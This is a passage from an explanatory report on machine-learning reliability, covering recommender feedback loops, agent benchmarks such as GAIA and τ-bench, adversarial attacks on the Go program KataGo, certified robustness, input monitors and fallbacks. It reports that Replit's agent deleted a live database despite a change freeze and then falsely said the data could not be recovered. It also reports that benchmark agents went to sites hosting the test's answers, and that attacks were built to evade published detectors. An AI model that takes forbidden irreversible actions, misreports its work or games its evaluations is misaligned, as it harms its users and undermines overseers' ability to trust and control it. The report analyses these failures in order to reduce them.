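*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) simulated what happens when many users go through this loop. The users' choices became more alike with each cycle, both across the whole population and between users with similar tastes. Users also got less benefit from what they chose, and some lost more than others. *T-RECS* (2021), another simulation, helps isolate the cause. Users became only slightly more alike when the recommender was trained once, but much more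 alike when it was trained repeatedly.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cites evidence that recommendations lead each person to explore more products while total demand concentrates on fewer of them. This evidence includes a randomised field experiment at an online retailer by Lee and Hosanagar (2018). Both effects can occur together if everyone discovers the same popular products. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found the same combination in simulations of repeated retraining on Amazon purchase data.

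Both the field experiment and the 2017 simulation showed people's choices converging, but only the simulation showed that recommendations left people worse off. The researchers could calculate each simulated user's loss because they had assigned the users' true tastes, while the retailer could record only what people bought. The field experiment also compared shoppers with and without recommendations, so it can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of having recommendations at all.

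If a recommender's users become more alike, that does not prove there is a feedback loop. In one setting in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender that learned from randomly chosen items made users more alike than one that learned from its own recommendations.

### Unstable lists and harmful goals

Retraining a network can change most of its top recommendations while barely changing its accuracy. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026), a drug research study, trained the same network three times with different random seeds to rank molecules by how likely they are to act on a protein. Accuracy varied little, but any two versions typically shared only about two of their top ten molecules, out of 468. In a separate test against laboratory measurements, no version was clearly better at finding molecules that worked.

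If a video service's network promotes upsetting videos to maximise viewing time, training it with a different random seed may change which videos it recommends but not how upsetting they are. One could test this by training several versions with different seeds and measuring the share of upsetting videos each recommends. If the share barely changes, the cause is the goal of maximising viewing time, not instability.

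Many of the best-known complaints about social media are of this kind, such as that feeds reward outrage or keep people scrolling late into the night. A method like FINEST would not help with them. The two faults can also combine, as when an angry post gets its first few hundred clicks by chance and the feed then promotes it because of them.

### Documented and inferred harm

There is strong evidence that rankings and shopping assistants are unstable, but little that this instability has hurt anyone. Allouah, Kireyev, Buecheler and their colleagues used mock purchases, so no customer overpaid and no seller lost income. Oh and colleagues suggest that unstable lists could frustrate users, or let an error in one patient's record change another patient's treatment, but their experiments measured only the lists.

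Studies with real people mostly concern faults other than fragility. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots in an experimental bookshop. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the two experiments had 2,012 participants, and a chatbot that actively persuaded people made them much more likely to choose sponsored books than ordinary search placement did. When participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, the researchers found no significant sign that those who had been persuaded valued their books less. A chatbot that persuades people because its designers told it to is working reliably, so this persuasion is not an example of fragility.

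The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a test in which AI agents traded volunteers' belongings. People with weaker agents got worse deals without noticing, but this reflects a difference in ability rather than fragility. In *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, the Australian consumer group CHOICE found that chatbots recommended poor appliances and potentially dangerous goods. However, a chatbot that recommends the same unsafe product every time is inaccurate rather than fragile.

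*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) says that evidence that an arbitrary change in a score alters what happens to a person is largely missing, and describes a way to get it. In a field experiment on college admissions, reviewers saw scores from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random, so any systematic difference in their decisions had to come from the choice of model. A shop could likewise show customers one of two equally accurate rankings at random, and compare what they paid, what they returned and which sellers lost business.

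## Software agents that carry out tasks

A language model with access to a company's files or customer accounts can do irreversible damage, while a shopping assistant that picks the wrong stapler wastes only a few dollars. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it an instruction and a list of tools, such as commands that search a database, edit a file or issue a refund. The model outputs a request to use one tool, a program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes a definition from OpenAI that stresses independent work and one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over how it does the task.

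Suppose that on 1 August someone asks an agent to delete all backups more than three months old. A tool lists a backup dated 04/07, meaning 4 July. If the model reads this as 7 April, the agent will delete a backup that is only four weeks old. A chatbot that misread the date would only produce a wrong sentence, which the user could correct.

### Fifteen models and two sets of tasks

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks to test agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds, and succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because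 earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

Their four dimensions of reliability are consistency, robustness, safety and predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

### Consistency over repeated runs

The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the score for that task is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

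and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on a task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. If it runs the task five times and the runs are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.999 per cent. Engineers call the chance that all runs succeed pass^k and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k, where k is the number of runs. The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, a blog post, complains that every AI lab reports pass@k and almost none reports pass^k, although a customer gets only one run.

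Two agents can have the same accuracy of 90 per cent but differ in consistency. One might fail on any task on any day. The other might succeed every time on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth, which gives it a consistency of 1. Its owner can find the bad task and give it to a person.

The first version of the paper used a faulty formula for outcome consistency. For a task with four successes in five runs, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The old formula multiplied this by 5/4 to get 0.20, divided that by 0.16 and subtracted the result from 1, which gives −0.25. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that negative scores were then replaced with 0, so every task with mixed results scored 0. The corrected score for this task is 0.36. The range of 30 to 75 per cent for outcome consistency in *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, is therefore out of date.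 Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists final GAIA scores from 0.58 to 0.84.

Even with these scores, the agents' results varied a lot between runs. If an agent succeeds in some of a task's five runs and fails in others, the task can score only 0.36 or 0.04. GPT-5.5's average of 0.60 on GAIA therefore means that it had mixed results on at least four tasks in ten. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged 0.84, had mixed results on between about a sixth and a quarter of tasks.

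Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness in word choice where a model's settings allowed it, so some of the variation between runs must come from other sources, such as rounding. Agents also chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Order can matter even when the actions are the same. For example, copying a table and then deleting the original leaves a copy, while deleting the original first leaves nothing to copy.

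### Rewording does more damage than broken tools

To measure robustness, the researchers changed one thing at a time and divided the accuracy with that change by the normal accuracy, as in the robot tests. They capped the score at 1. The table shows the results for the 15 agents on GAIA.

| Change | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Different data formats | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
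| Tool faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The median agent lost 18 per cent of its successes when tasks were reworded. GPT-4o wrote the new versions in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. In one example, it turned a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower into "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". Some of the loss may not be due to fragility, because GAIA requires a near-exact match to the expected answer. If GPT-4o dropped a detail about the required answer format, a sensible reply could be marked wrong.

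The format changes included writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM and renaming "flight_number" as "flightNumber". These had little effect on most agents. Tool faults, such as timeouts and server errors, lowered accuracy by more than 5 per cent for only one agent of the 15. But this test was milder than it sounds. The researchers triggered a fault in 20 per cent of calls, and their program then retried the call up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. By the paper's pseudocode, the agent therefore received an error in only

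0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1 per cent

of calls. An agent that made 20 calls would have about a one in three chance of encountering any error at all. The high scores are good evidence that agents cope with an occasional failed call and weak evidence about a long outage. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, varies the level of both task changes and tool faults, which is a better way to find the point at which an agent breaks down.

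Rewording does less harm when the task leaves few ways to go wrong. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 lost none of its successes to rewording and 8 per cent to format changes, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The older GPT-5.2 lost 13 and 11 per cent respectively (Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). With only 26 tasks, differences of a few points could be chance. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that misreads an airline request still takes one of a few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can run an entirely different web search.

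Models also succeed less often when they receive the same instructions over several messages. The Working Prototype describes a study by Microsoft and Salesforce researchers, who tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The success rate fell from around 90 per cent when the models received a task in one message to around 65 per cent when they received it over several.

### The models of 2026

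The final version added four models from 2026. The table's GAIA results for Google come from Princeton's *Provider* page. The results for GPT-5.5 come from Princeton's *Agent* page, and its detailed scores come from the GAIA page. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
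|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Google's newer models improved on every measure in the table, but Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's overall reliability was 0.89, so a buyer who saw only one of the two tests could misjudge it. These scores don't cover models released after May 2026.

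On safety, recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The combined safety score can look excellent even when violations are frequent, because it multiplies the violation rate by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 per cent of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 1 is the worst, which gives a score of 0.96. At that rate, an airline that handles 10,000 requests a day would have 640 violations a day, which it would be unlikely to accept.

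### Whether reliability really lags

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Average accuracy over both sets of tasks rises from 16.7 per cent for the least accurate of the 15 agents to 80.0 per cent for the most accurate, while overall reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.85. The two scales behave differently, which complicates the comparison.

The consistency formula gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. The least accurate agent on GAIA answered 12.9 per cent of the questions correctly and scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered 79.2 per cent correctly. As an agent goes from failing every time to succeeding every time, its score can fall before it rises, so the trend in this score can be flat even if agents have improved greatly. Robustness scores also have little room to rise, since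 the least accurate agent already scored 0.92 overall and the most accurate scored 0.97.

The predictability score errs in the opposite direction. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always states full confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 59.0 per cent accuracy and a predictability score of 0.60, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had 80.8 per cent and 0.82. Nearly all of this apparent gain in reliability could come from higher accuracy.

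A separate measure, discrimination, gives stronger evidence of a lag than the overall score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The two Gemini models scored 0.53 and 0.52. The newer one makes far fewer mistakes, but its confidence is no better as a guide to which answers a person should check.

In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues address some objections to their work. They accept that their choice of measures is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. Reliability may also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, but they think this would take an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent for agents that work alone where the stakes are high. Finally, reliability may be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through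 their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will stay linear, because they expect the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as the step from 90 to 99.

Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* raises a more basic objection, having found that agents' failures on routine business tasks were mostly stable: a retry gave the same wrong answer, and models from rival labs failed the same task in the same way. If so, the main fault is a misunderstanding of the task, not fragility, and running the agent five times would not expose it. The GAIA results are consistent with both explanations, since Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same outcome every time on most tasks but not on a substantial minority. Toloka, which provides data for training and testing AI, has a commercial interest in the diagnosis because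 it sells a remedy for poor understanding, but the distinction is right, and a high consistency score can hide this kind of failure.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it then ran a command that deleted the application's live database. According to Lemkin's public account, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

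The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. He restored the database by rolling it back to an earlier state. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

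The loss was temporary only because a backup existed and Lemkin did not rely on the agent's answer. That answer, the agent's second error, could have done more lasting harm than the first if he had given up or overwritten the old data.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have revealed the weakness before release, for example by checking whether the agent still obeys a rule against deleting the database when someone rewords the rule. This is plausible only if the testers had thought to include that rule and had run the test often enough. If an agent deletes a database once in 1,000 runs, five test runs would miss the problem 99.5 per cent of the time.

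### Fragility, misunderstanding or rule-breaking

The deletion has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have been fragile, so that a slightly different instruction or query result would have led it to stop. It may have misunderstood the freeze, for instance by applying it to the program's code but not the data. Or it may have broken a rule it had understood, because deleting the database seemed to serve the task.

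In messages that Lemkin published, the agent attributed the deletion to panic after its database queries returned no results. An empty result can mean that a table has no records or that the query was wrong, so this explanation would fit the pattern of a misread result followed by an irreversible step. But the model generated the explanation afterwards, when Lemkin asked for one, so it is weak evidence of what caused the command.

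Engineers could learn more by recreating the situation just before the deletion, with a copy of the database, and running the agent several hundred times with different wordings of the freeze. If the agent deleted the copy in 2 per cent of runs with one wording and 40 per cent with another, that would be fragility. If it did so in 95 per cent of runs whatever the wording, fragility would be a poor explanation, and engineers could then ask the agent, in separate runs, whether the freeze covers the database. A wrong answer would suggest misunderstanding, and a right one would suggest rule-breaking. A low rate under every wording would settle little, since an agent that understands a rule may still break it occasionally. The public accounts describe only one run, so they are not enough to determine whether the cause was fragility, misunderstanding or rule-breaking.

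Other cases are easier to classify. While checking GAIA, the Princeton researchers found many runs in which an agent went straight to a website that hosted the test's answers. An odd wording does not explain something that happened so often. It looks more like steady pursuit of a high score, and whether it counts as rule-breaking depends on whether anyone had forbidden it. (The researchers have since blocked these sites.)

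An agent can also break a rule because it is fragile. One τ-bench rule forbids exceptions for customers who appeal to sympathy or falsely claim authority. If an agent refuses a refund to a calm customer but grants one to an upset customer with the same ticket, an irrelevant change in the input caused the violation, and the agent need not have intended it.

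## What reduces the faults and the harm

If a company's agent refunds upset customers who are owed nothing, the company can retrain the network until a customer's tone no longer affects refunds. It can also leave the network unchanged and have a fixed program check every refund against the ticket. Retraining aims to prevent wrong outputs. The check can keep a wrong output from becoming a wrong action even when retraining has missed a case, but it catches only the kinds of errors someone thought to check for.

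### Training on attacks

*Adversarial training* is the most widely studied way to make a network sturdier. For each training picture, a program searches for the small change that most increases the network's error. The engineers then adjust the weights so that the network labels the changed picture correctly, and repeat the search, because the new weights have new weak points. In symbols, they choose the weights that minimise the average over all training pictures of

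max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)

where y is the correct label and the loss measures how wrong the output is. Ordinary training minimises the same average with δ fixed at zero.

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the most robust network labels 75.28 per cent correctly when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On unaltered photographs it scores 93.6 per cent, while the best ordinary network scores 99.5 per cent, so the robust network makes nearly 13 times as many errors. Some of that gap comes from comparing different designs. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could compare networks of the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average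 of 8.5 percentage points.

Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. If the ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets every attacked picture wrong, the robust one makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 7 per cent of the pictures. A car on ordinary roads will hardly ever face attacks that often, but a spam filter might. This calculation gives all errors equal weight, but preventing a single attack that could kill someone may justify the loss of accuracy.

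OpenAI now uses very large-scale adversarial training for its language models, but *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) still describes robustness as "far from solved".

### A superhuman Go program

Go is a good place to test such defences because its rules are simple and its best programs play far better than any person. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest public program when the research began, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It plays better when it searches more positions before each move.

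In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker by having it play against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Against amateurs, the attacker loses. Human experts can learn this method and use it to beat KataGo unaided.

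KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from hand-written positions containing such rings. The share was 0.08 per cent from December 2022 and later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers that beat it (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). Wu added positions from those attacks in February 2024. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version.

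Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In one, they ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the other, they built a program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly compare distant points on the board. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from neighbouring points, and this had seemed a plausible reason for its failure to recognise large rings.

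| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker when the program searched 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 27% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. The two versions of KataGo faced different attackers, so the rise from 27 to 56 per cent does not mean that KataGo got worse.

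All four of these attackers used rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained why learning some rings doesn't protect against others. Rings seldom arise when a program plays against itself, and they vary in size, in the space they enclose and in the groups inside and outside them, among other things. The network does not generalise well enough from one combination to the next, so an attacker needs to find only one that the training missed. Training robots on altered camera images had a similar limit, as it protected only against the changes it included.

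The researchers also found a "gift attack", which doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attacker won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but won less often against deeper search.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later result that looks better but comes from an easier test. The researchers mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network and started 720 games from positions that already contained a ring. The original attacker won 23.91 per cent of them, compared with 70.44 per cent against a purely convolutional network. The researchers did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. This matters because Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost only 2.5 per cent of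 games to the original attacker, even with a much shallower search, but 78 per cent to one trained against it.

The defences did make attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, and one new attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096. These attackers could consult the program's network as often as they liked. Fooling a car whose network is secret is harder, as the rooftop tests on commercial cars suggest.

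### A guarantee within a radius

Adversarial training doesn't show whether a stronger attack would succeed. *Randomised smoothing* does provide a guarantee, and it works for a network of any size, unlike the formal proofs for the aircraft networks. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the picture without changing that label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label under noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The label stays the same for every change shorter than

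R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the same inverse bell-curve function as before. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16.

With two labels, the reason is fairly simple. A change δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all networks that give label A with probability p_A before the move, the one that suffers most has a flat border at right angles to δ. Its probability of giving label A falls to

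Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers this from 99 per cent to about 91, and a change of length 1 to about 63. The majority is lost only at a length of 1.16. No real network can do worse than this one, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,000, or about 194, which is about 170 times the certified radius. As with the linear classifier, a deliberately chosen change does far more damage per unit of length than a random one.

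Strong noise also hides details that the network needs. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, show the cost:

| Certified radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified at that radius | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The method is slow too. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample. It needs about 690 noisy copies that all get the same label to establish with 99.9 per cent confidence that p_A is at least 0.99. A car camera that takes 20 pictures a second would require almost 14,000 runs of the network every second, although many can happen in parallel.

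Later versions clean the noisy copies before classifying them, so that engineers can use an ordinary network. The cleaning introduces errors, which amount to a small distribution shift. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for the noise that leads to the most harmful cleaning errors and trains the classifier on the results. It reports higher certified accuracy on three standard image collections, including ImageNet.

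### What the guarantee leaves out

A certified label can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a classifier which gives every picture the same label would earn a certificate for all of them. An attacked picture can also earn one. If stickers have already changed a sign's label from "stop" to "speed limit", the certificate may only guarantee that further small changes won't change it back.

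The distances are also small compared with the changes people can make to a real sign. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by all 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels affects 1,200 colour values, and within a radius of 1 it could shift each of them by only about 7 levels. Any sticker that a passer-by would notice therefore falls outside the guarantee, as does rotating the sign by a few degrees.

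Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may weaken security, since an attacker who can see them can rule out the changes they cover, and an owner who trusts them may skip other precautions. This is a good reason to keep certificates private and describe them accurately, but a weaker reason not to use them, because the guarantee holds for any change within the radius, even from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

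### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also pair the network with a monitor that scores how familiar each input looks and rejects those that score below a threshold. The simplest score is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen label.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly rejected 5 per cent of familiar pictures. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the monitor then detected 65.3 per cent of pictures from another collection when it used the simple score, and 95.7 per cent when it used their improved score, ODIN.

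A false alarm rate of 5 per cent is still far too high for a car, which would get one false alarm a second at 20 pictures a second. If false alarms were independent, acting only after five in a row would reduce them to about one every 44 hours of driving. But successive pictures are not independent, so the real rate would be higher. Waiting for five pictures also takes a quarter of a second.

Inputs that differ only slightly from the training data are harder to detect. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested monitors on objects that resemble ImageNet's classes but belong to none of them. The simple score ranked a familiar picture above an unfamiliar one about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Deliberate attacks are harder still to detect. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten published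 detectors they examined by designing attacks to evade them.

This kind of monitor also can't help when the network recognises its input but the system then makes a bad decision. The Waymo car in San Antonio had detected the floodwater before it drove in.

### Declining to answer

After a monitor rejects an input, the system can abstain and pass the case to a person. This also works for familiar inputs if the system's confidence predicts its errors well. Suppose an agent would get 80 of 100 tasks right, and it hands over the 20 it is least confident about. It gets all 80 remaining tasks right if its confidence scores are perfect, but only about 64 if they are useless. In the second case, its accuracy is still 80 per cent, and a person has done a fifth of the work for little benefit.

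On the airline tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence predicted whether it was right barely better than guessing, so having it abstain when unsure would have helped little. The people who receive the cases it abstains on must also judge them independently, and the mammogram experiment showed that independent judgment can fail badly when people see the machine's answer.

Abstaining works better for systems that give advice than for systems that control machines. A triage program can refer an unclear message to a nurse, but a car moving at 60 mph must still be steered.

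### Two sensors with a shared weakness

A second sensor can detect what the first misses. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss 1 per cent of 1 per cent of pedestrians, or 0.01 per cent.

Suppose two sensors each miss 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain. The shared cause makes both fail 0.1 per cent of the time. The remaining misses, 0.9 per cent for each sensor, coincide by chance 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.0081 per cent of the time. In total, both sensors fail together about 0.11 per cent of the time, 11 times the 0.01 per cent for independent sensors.

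In general, if each sensor misses a share p and a fraction β of its misses have a shared cause, both miss with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The βp term dominates unless β is very small. A third sensor with the same weakness would lower the total only from 0.108 to about 0.1 per cent, while reducing β from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the total to about 0.02 per cent. Engineers therefore gain more from adding a sensor that fails for different reasons, such as radar, which can work in fog, than from adding another copy of an existing one.

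The car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If it brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it misses few pedestrians but has nearly twice as many false alarms. If it brakes only when both do, false alarms become rare, but it misses almost 2 per cent of pedestrians. Backup systems also have to be switched on. Volvo's emergency brakes might have saved Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, but they were off whenever Uber's system was driving.

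### A simple controller that takes over

A *fallback* is a simpler behaviour, such as stopping or handing over to a person, that takes over when the main system appears unreliable. In one common arrangement, called Simplex, a neural network normally controls the machine, and a simple controller that engineers have proved safe serves as the backup. A third program switches between them.

The system has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. In the example from the section on feedback loops, the car's distance from the middle of the lane grows by 5 per cent a step without correction. If the steering can correct at most 0.05 metres per step, no controller can bring the car back once it is more than 1 metre from the middle, because the drift is then more than 0.05 metres per step.

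The switch should happen at 0.9 metres rather than 1 metre, because the network might steer the wrong way in the step before. From 0.9 metres, the deviation can grow in one step to at most 1.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.995 metres, which is just recoverable. If the sensor that measures the deviation can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the switch must happen at a reading of 0.8 metres. Within that limit, the network can steer in any way. Proving that the car stays recoverable doesn't require proving anything about the network's weights, but it does require an accurate model of the car and a correct bound on the sensor's error.

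Ullrich and colleagues note that switching from an AI system to a traditional one at a safety threshold works for many kinds of system but restricts what the AI can do. In the example, the car loses a fifth of its usable lane. They also mention predictive safety filters, which use a model of the machine's motion to help keep a learning system within safe limits.

A simple controller can fail when the parts it relies on are faulty. In *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025) consider a spacecraft that turns itself with four spinning wheels, some of which have lost part of their force. A conventional controller designed for healthy wheels cannot guarantee that the spacecraft's error stays bounded. To compensate, they add a neural network's command to the conventional one and let a single layer of the network keep learning in flight. They prove that the error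 shrinks to within a fixed bound, provided that every wheel retains some force and the wheels can counteract the disturbances.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and started to pull over out of traffic, as it was designed to do in that case. The woman was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

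Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most minor collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. But to choose correctly between pulling over and staying put, the car has to identify what it hit. A fallback is most likely to start when the system has just misjudged something, so it should depend as little as possible on the system's interpretation of the scene.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles so that they would stay stopped after such a collision. The company estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Engineers would need 30 million to 300 million miles of driving without such a collision to rule out rates that low, according to the formula for tests without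 a failure. Simulated collisions are a more practical way to find such a fault, provided someone thinks to include a case with a person under the car.

### Waymo cars in a power cut

Stopping can also cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but so many asked for help at once that the replies came late.

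Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get five. If a power cut raises this to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait ten minutes for an answer. A test with one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal this delay.

The cars all relied on the same remote staff, and the power cut made many of them request help at once. Remote help is a good fallback when a single car can't determine how to proceed, but a company must also plan for events that affect the whole fleet. Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue for remote help, but it would also remove a check in some cases where the car is wrong.

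### Confirmation and backups for software agents

Unlike a car, a software agent can usually stop safely. The main danger comes from steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, sending an email or paying out money. Developers can let the agent read and draft freely but require a person's approval before these steps.

The software around the model has to enforce the approval requirement. Jason Lemkin's instruction to freeze changes did not stop Replit's agent from deleting the database, because the agent still had the access to do it. If the database blocks every deletion that lacks an approval code, and the agent doesn't have the code, then misreading an instruction can't cause a deletion, however the instruction is worded.

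What the person sees before approving matters as much. When the agent misread a backup's date as 7 April instead of 4 July, a reviewer could not notice the mistake from a request to "delete old backups", but could from a message such as "delete the backup of 4 July, 28 days old", as long as an ordinary program takes the date from the file's own record. If the agent writes the message, it may repeat its mistake, as Replit's agent did when it wrongly reported that the data were beyond recovery.

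Asking a person to approve too many steps defeats the purpose, because someone who approves 200 harmless steps a day will probably approve a harmful one too. Developers can reduce the number of requests by making more steps reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a folder that empties after 30 days. For refunds, a fixed program can check the amount against the booking and ask a person only when the two differ.

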